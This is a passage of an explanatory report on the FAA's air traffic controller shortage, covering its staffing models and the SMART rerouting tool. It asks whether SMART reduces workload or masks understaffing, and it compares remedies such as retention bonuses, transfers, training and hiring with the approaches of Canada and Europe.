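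In its new plan, the FAA describes 1.87 as a reduction from 2.14. Replacing 2.14 with 1.87 lowers the old target of 14,633 to about 12,790, which accounts for nearly 90% of the cut. However, both 1.87 and the new target are slightly higher than in the FAA's earlier model.

The union called the FAA's model "the root cause of the staffing crisis we now face". The committee thought that the FAA's model might allow too little time for other duties and that the joint model probably allowed too much. It preferred the FAA's model, mainly because that model can forecast future needs, but had no data showing that either was accurate. The two 2024 targets differ by about 2,400 controllers, which is more than the entire present gap, so even the size of the shortage is uncertain.

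Michael McCormick of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who helped develop the joint model, says the FAA needs to hire more than 2,000 controllers a year for at least three years, whichever model it uses (WUSF, *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*, 2026).

### Does SMART lower workload?

The FAA's workforce plan links a "SMART, strategic and proactive" airspace design to lower workload, stress and fatigue. Daleo also reported in April, in *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, that SMART was meant to reduce workload significantly. It could plausibly do so for controllers whose sectors often fill up, if traffic managers use it to spread out a rush of flights.

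The early use of SMART was too small to have had much effect. If its 3.6 reroutes a day were spread evenly, each of the 22 centers would get about one every six days. The FAA has not published any measurement of controllers' workload before and after SMART. It could compare days with similar traffic and weather by how often sectors exceed their limits, how many instructions controllers give, or how controllers rate their own workload.

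Speaking about the FAA's modernization in general, union president Nick Daniels called new technology a "force multiplier" that leaves controllers more time for critical work when it "handles more of the routine", according to Michigan Public's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026). His description fits digital messages to pilots better than SMART, because those messages replace instructions that controllers would otherwise read out. At SMART's launch five months later, the union said it could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce.

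Fatigue from overtime is a separate problem. SMART may reduce the number of aircraft a controller handles on a sixth 10-hour day, but the controller still works that day unless the facility can staff fewer positions or find more controllers.

### Can fewer controllers handle the same traffic?

When the FAA lowered its staffing target, it said technology and better scheduling would let it manage with fewer people, according to The Star's *FAA cuts air traffic controller staffing target* (2026). But the revised availability factor estimates how much time controllers have, and includes no measured savings from SMART or any other new tool. Margaret Wallace, who teaches aviation management at the Florida Institute of Technology, told WUSF that "everything depends" on the technology the FAA introduces, and that there had been no real discussion of it.

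The FAA says that scheduling controllers to spend an average of 5 hours of an eight-hour shift on position would provide enough capacity to meet its targets. The average fell from 4.68 hours in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. The arithmetic is reasonable, since 5 hours is 25% more than 4 and the staffing gap is about 14% of the current certified workforce. But some of the time off position falls at night or between rushes, when the facility doesn't need another controller. The timekeeping system also counts some training and other duties as available time, so controllers have less spare time than the records show.

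Facility managers still write schedules by hand. The FAA calls this "difficult to understand", although it acquired scheduling software, began testing it with the union in 2012 and never put it into general use. McCormick says new schedules would be subject to bargaining with the union. With a forecast of the busy hours days ahead, managers could move shifts to match. The FAA has not published a test of SMART for this purpose.

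Comparing flights per controller before and after SMART would not show whether it had eased the shortage. That ratio had already risen by about 17% since 2015 (using 2024 flights and the 2025 workforce), while overtime costs more than tripled. Airlines may also use any capacity that SMART frees to add flights, and the FAA would then need as many controllers as before.

Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years as an FAA controller, called SMART "another tool in the toolbox" and doubted it would do much about the shortage. He later told KUNR it was a step in the right direction but not a "cure all".

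### Could SMART hide understaffing?

Brookings' *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them* summarizes the usual argument that a shortage need not make flying less safe, because understaffed facilities slow traffic down. The resulting delays show where controllers are missing. SMART could make those delays less visible, since its inputs include controller staffing.

Suppose a center has too few people to open two neighboring sectors separately, so it runs them as one, with a limit of 19 aircraft instead of 38. If the forecast is 25, six flights are over the limit. Without SMART, managers might hold them on the ground and report a staffing delay. With it, they could plan hours ahead to route the six around the sector, adding a few minutes to each flight.

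That would be better for passengers and safe for the controllers, but the record might show only six successful reroutes. The FAA would count them as time saved if it compared them with the delay the flights would otherwise have had. With full staffing, the flights would not have needed to be delayed or rerouted.

Steering flights away from a facility could also lower its official staffing requirement. The FAA's staffing model starts from the traffic each facility handled in the previous year. If SMART regularly moved flights out of a thinly staffed center, its recorded traffic would fall, and so would its calculated need for controllers. The center could then appear closer to full staffing without gaining any controllers.

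There is no evidence that this has happened, and the FAA has not published the reasons for SMART's reroutes. The agency could guard against the problem by recording, for every suggestion, whether staffing had reduced a sector's limit and what the limit would have been with a full team. The staffing model could then include the flights that the facility would have handled if fully staffed.

### Who reviews the suggestions?

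The FAA generally fills traffic manager jobs with certified controllers. The committee warned that another FAA planning tool, for managing departures on the ground, might increase the need for traffic managers. It said the FAA should count controllers who move into those jobs as losses. In its workforce plan, the FAA expects to lose 212 controllers to promotions in 2026 but does not say how many will work on SMART.

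Reviewing a few suggestions a day takes almost no time. The cost would be higher if each center needed an extra reviewer throughout the day. For 22 centers and 16 hours a day, using the same 1,040 hours per person, the calculation is

22 × 16 × 365 / 1,040 = 123.5, or about 124 people

Existing managers might do all of this work, and reviewers may be able to spend more than 5 hours of a shift at their screens. But if SMART needed 124 extra people, it would have to save 352 position hours a day elsewhere to offset them. The FAA has not published how much time managers spend on suggestions or how many specialists work in the Washington office.

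### Staffing delays in Canada and Europe

Canada cut its staffing delays mainly by getting more hours from experienced controllers. Nav Canada, the nonprofit that runs the country's air traffic control, has more than 2,100 controllers and is about 170 short of its target. Its chief executive, Mark Cooper, said that delays from staffing constraints and airspace bottlenecks fell 85% in summer 2026 compared with mid-2025 (CityNews, *Air traffic controller shortage persists*, 2026). Nav Canada had rehired more than 50 retired controllers on contract, paid extra for high-demand shifts and restricted the use of accumulated time off at peak times.

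The 50 retirees were only about 2.4% of the workforce. Delays start when demand exceeds a sector's limit, so a few qualified people can prevent many delays if they work at the right places and times. But the delay figure is the company's own, combines staffing with other bottlenecks, and is measured against an unusually bad summer. It also doesn't separate the effect of the retirees from that of the shift incentives.

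EUROCONTROL records a cause for each traffic restriction and has a category for controller staffing, separate from sector capacity and weather. The FAA's delay statistics put staffing delays in an "other" category. EUROCONTROL's method makes a shortage easier to notice, although a center that closes a sector for lack of staff could still report the delay as a capacity problem. If the FAA adopted a staffing category, it would also need to apply it to SMART's reroutes, or the category would miss flights that SMART moved in advance.

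### Remedies that add controllers

The table compares the main remedies. Retention bonuses and transfers work fastest because they use people who are already certified.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Size of the effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention bonuses | Immediate | Kept almost 400 controllers and supervisors in 2025 | Controllers usually have to retire at 56 |
| Transfers between facilities | About 1.5 years | Could draw on at least 1,700 surplus staff at terminal facilities | Few move to the facilities that need them |
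| More training capacity | Depends on finding instructors | Simulators may shorten training by up to 27% | Instructors often come from the same workforce |
| Hiring | About 5 years at large facilities | 6,900 hires planned for 2026–2028 | Many trainees leave or fail |

The 2025 bonuses cost about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 for each person who stayed. The bonuses only delay retirements, so the FAA still needs replacements a few years later.

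Transfers could do more to relieve the shortage. Of the 218 controllers who left overstaffed facilities each year, only 45 went to facilities more than 10% below their staffing targets. The committee recommended stronger incentives to move. But no en route center was more than 10% above its target, so there is no pool of surplus center controllers to send to New York or Albuquerque, and controllers from terminal facilities would have to learn a different job.

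Certifying new controllers takes much longer. The committee calculated an average of at least 4.8 years from a tentative job offer to full certification at an en route center, and 5.5 years at the largest terminal facilities, where most controllers first work at a smaller one. GAO gives a range of 2 to 6 years from application. An inspector general's review put the failure rate among trainees above 30% in 2024 (TripInfo's *US watchdog to review high failure rate*). GAO found that 43% of people who applied between 2017 and 2022 and started at the academy were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024.

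About 4% of applicants reached the academy. If 57% of those stay, about 2.3% of applicants become controllers, which agrees with the figure of about 2% in Scripps News' *FAA chief predicts fewer air traffic control delays this summer*.

These losses explain why a hiring surge adds so few certified controllers at first. The FAA expects to hire 6,900 people and lose 5,307 in the three years to September 2028. Many of the additional staff will still be in training, so the number of certified controllers will rise by only 618, leaving it about 1,250 below the new target. The FAA is adopting a measure that counts each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller. If the 4,493 people training at facilities in 2028 each counted as 28% of one on average, the total would meet the target without any more certified controllers. Counting trainees is reasonable because they work some positions alone,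 but a facility that relies on them too heavily delays their full certification.

Bedford says the training system is full. Simulators and college courses can relieve the academy, and the FAA (2026) says simulators can cut new controllers' training time by up to 27%. That would save at most about 10 months in three years of facility training, and it would not shorten the medical and security checks that come before training. Facilities also need experienced controllers to supervise trainees on live traffic, and FAA officials told GAO that short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release staff to teach at the academy.

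In December 2025, Bedford told Congress that "we'll never catch up" under the existing structure, according to Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan*. In its May 2026 plan, the FAA aims to hire slightly more people each year, but it still forecasts a shortage in 2028, the year by which it wants SMART and the rest of FMDS fully in place.
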